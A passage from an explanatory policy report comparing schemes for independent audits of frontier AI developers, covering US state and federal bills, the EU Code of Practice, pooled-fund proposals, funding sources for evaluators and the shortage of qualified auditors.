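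Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in Congress in July 2026, but Congress had not passed it by December. The bill would require independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed through the Department of Commerce to audit the largest developers every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might encourage small evaluators that can't afford to defend a case, but it would also remove one penalty for careless work.

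Illinois will let a developer comply with its law by following designated federal rules, as long as those rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Congress could still override the Illinois law with a weaker one.

Little is known about the voluntary accord that the White House and leading developers reached in September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which developers choose and pay their evaluators. In August, according to AInauten's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but would not disclose its contents. Outsiders therefore can't check whether anyone follows the framework.

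### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The field is small enough that a developer could plausibly find no one, but because developers run the search themselves, it could be hard to tell a real shortage from a half-hearted search.

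In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications these evaluators should have and how independent they should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Until the Office decides, each developer has considerable freedom to judge whether its own evaluator qualifies.

The AI Act also gives the Commission the power to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that could give these evaluators access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that run it, and anything the developer's own employees can use. If the final rules keep this, the Commission's experts would have a legal right to the access that METR has at Anthropic only with the company's consent. The Commission will probably use the power for investigations rather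 than routine checks.

The table compares the schemes. A dash means that Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the law or bill leaves the point open.

| Scheme | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who approves evaluators | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Nobody, but auditors must be competent | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Company, if it wants an IVO | Usually the company | Government Operations Agency | Criteria for IVOs; no duty to publish findings |
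| California AB 1405 | Audited company | Usually the audited company | Same agency, through a register | Auditors' details; no duty to publish findings |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Company, if it wants an IVO | – | Department of Consumer Protection | – |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | – | – | Department of Commerce | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Usually the developer | Nobody yet | Findings go mainly to the AI Office |
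| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Nobody known | Nothing known |

### A pooled fund, from fee to report

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers no longer choose their evaluators. Legislators would decide which uses of AI are risky enough to need independent checks. Companies that develop or use AI systems for these uses would have to pay a fee in advance, based on their size and how much work the evaluation is likely to take. A company with several complex models would pay more than one with a single simple product.

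A fund administrator would receive the money. It would sit within the body that approves IVOs but have separate governance, with no role for companies or IVOs. A public body would approve its budget, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the board that oversees American financial auditors. The administrator would divide the money into five accounts. The largest would presumably pay for ordinary evaluations. Another would pay for repeat tests and responses to incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The remaining three would cover shared methods and help for new evaluators, public reporting, and administration.

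Suppose a company wants to sell schools an AI tutor built on another developer's model. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) approved for both education and the necessary tests would bid to evaluate it. Each would submit a plan stating the question it would answer, the version of the system it would test, its methods and the evidence it needed. A committee whose members served fixed terms and declared conflicts of interest would reject technically weak or insecure plans before comparing prices. If several IVOs qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The company could object that the chosen IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it could not choose the replacement.

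If the company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator would decide whether it had to. The IVO could conclude that it had too little evidence to reach a verdict, so the company couldn't pass by withholding information. The fund would pay in stages as the IVO collected its data, delivered its evidence and submitted its report. It would pay no more for a favourable report or for finding extra failures. The administrator would not see the findings.

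The IVO would send its full report to the company and the oversight body. The public would get a standard statement of what the IVO had tested, the overall result and its limits, and anonymous statistics from many evaluations. For the most capable models, this could tell the public less than it learns now. METR's published review of Anthropic's February 2026 report explained exactly what was wrong with the staff survey, whereas a standard statement might have conveyed only that METR agreed with the conclusion. Giving the IVO the right to publish its own redacted report, as METR does, would fix this without changing how evaluations are funded.

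An older plan from Koivula and Tlaie is simpler and voluntary. Developers would contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they calculated as roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. A fund run by an independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors. However, a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending and so contribute far less than one that builds its own data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous. A fee based on the work involved avoids this problem.

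Both plans resemble an earlier arrangement for steam boilers. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Because it insured the boilers it inspected, a bad inspection could cost its members money. AI developers that share the cost of evaluations but not the cost of accidents have less reason to want strict evaluations.

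### Four ways to pay an evaluator

An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays depends on that developer for repeat work. A compulsory funding pool removes this dependence, and a similar change probably helped make auditors in the Gujarat trial more honest.

Donations also free an evaluator from relying on clients, but donors decide which work gets done. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications for evaluation grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. It set a higher bar for companies than for non-profits, and a funder with enough influence could shape the field with such a rule. In August 2026 METR announced $71 million in commitments, about fourteen times the largest of those grants. Donors can support one well-known evaluator on a large scale, but a new group with a two-year grant will have to seek more money long before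 it has built a reputation.

Government funding can pay for large teams and doesn't depend on developers or foundations. But ministers may want their country's AI industry to succeed, or may cut the budget of an institute that becomes inconvenient. Government involvement doesn't necessarily prevent ratings shopping. When the American safety institute chose Scale AI as an outside evaluator, Scale advertised that developers could test their models with it and then decide whether to share the results with the government.

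| Source of money | Dependence on the developer | Ratings shopping | Dependence on one funder | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays its chosen evaluator | High | Likely unless all reports are public | Low if it has many clients | Low |
| Donations | Low for money, high for access | Possible if the developer controls publication | Often high | Low |
| Government budget | Low if the law guarantees access | Possible if sharing results is voluntary | High | High |
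| Compulsory pooled fund | Low if the law guarantees access | Low | Very high | Moderate to high |

A pooled fund makes evaluators independent of developers, but they all then depend on the fund. If the fund's committee had no interest in deception by models, for example, evaluators of deception might disappear. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve some money for new methods and new evaluators, but the same administrator would control that money too. Evaluators as a group would be safer if some kept their donors, and those evaluators could also study risks that legislators had left out.

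Mixed funding can also help a single organisation stay independent. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the American environmental regulator and the motor industry. The two funders have different interests, and one committee chooses the research while another reviews it. Either funder could still withdraw its support. Setting money aside in advance gives more protection, but only for a time. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

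None of the four funding sources guarantees access, which may matter more than money for evaluating the most dangerous systems. Adan and colleagues recommend written access terms that last several years and state how they can be renewed. A developer then couldn't reward or punish an evaluator for what it wrote about the current model by granting or withholding access to the next one.

### Stricter rules and fewer evaluators

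Rules that strengthen independence can leave too few evaluators to choose from. Suppose only three organisations can test for a certain risk. If a ban on other business with the developer excludes one, and compulsory rotation excludes the one that did the work last year, only one remains. Random assignment is then pointless, and the developer knows years in advance which organisation will do each evaluation.

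AEF-1's rule on shares has a similar drawback. Former employees know a developer's systems better than almost anyone, but many hold shares they can't yet sell, so they would have to step aside from evaluating that company. They could still evaluate its rivals, though they would have a financial reason to find fault.

The cooling-off periods proposed by Brundage and colleagues would temporarily shrink the field further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and Koivula and Tlaie both favour rotation, because evaluators and clients can grow too familiar with each other. Rotating individuals rather than whole organisations could limit the loss of evaluators, as could applying the strictest rules only to the people who write the conclusions. Under the second approach, former employees could explain how a system works but would not judge whether it is safe.

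The timetable makes the shortage worse. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the field has about a year and a half to prepare for the Illinois audits. California's criteria for IVOs are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so they may come too late to guide the first auditors. If specialists are scarce, developers will probably turn to large consultancies and accounting firms, which have staff and audit procedures but often sell AI services too. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, which would exclude many of the firms best able to expand quickly.

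Licensing may favour the same large firms. To avoid regulating licensed accountants twice, AB 1405 counts them as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own profession's standards, and the accountancy board investigates complaints against them. A small AI laboratory has to develop its procedures from scratch and keep records for ten years.

The register's cost could be a larger barrier. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme. The final law lets the state recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If the estimate still holds, full recovery would cost each auditor $250,000 to $500,000 a year if 20 register, or $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 do. The state could charge less and pay the rest itself, which may be worthwhile if it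 wants small specialists to take part.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest judging a small evaluator by its written protocols and declarations of interest, rather than expecting it to have a compliance department. They would also let specialists bid together for funding, with one of them responsible for the result. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might bid for that funding, so they have an interest in keeping small firms eligible, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

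### Immature methods and secrets

Developers reasonably object to compulsory evaluation because nobody yet agrees on how to do it. The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessments "where appropriate", leaving developers to judge when they are useful and how deep they should go. The government institutes' network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns of the limits of automated tests in its guide for third-party evaluators (2026). A licence could give a weak test more authority than it deserves, and if every licensed evaluator had to use the same approved tests, they would all miss the same flaws.

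This is a better argument against specifying the tests in law than against requiring audits. An auditor doesn't need a perfect measure of danger to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether its report matches its records, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. For harder questions, Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as methods improve and require evaluators to say when no reliable method exists. A regulator could also approve evaluators for their competence and honesty but let them choose their own methods, which would preserve some diversity.

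The risk of leaks is harder to deal with. A Google-supported report from RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, proposes common tiers of access matched to the security risks. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators examine material in controlled environments and withdraw approval from any that mishandled it. These measures cost money, so they too favour large evaluators, unless a public body or a pooled fund provides a secure site that small ones can share.

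Developers could also use security rules as an excuse to keep out evaluators they dislike. The arbitrator in the pooled-fund plan and the Commission's legal power in Europe are both meant to prevent this. Illinois gives auditors a right to what they reasonably need, but its audit provisions don't appoint anyone to settle disputes quickly. An auditor obstructed by a developer may therefore have to record the gap in its report and hope that the attorney general acts.
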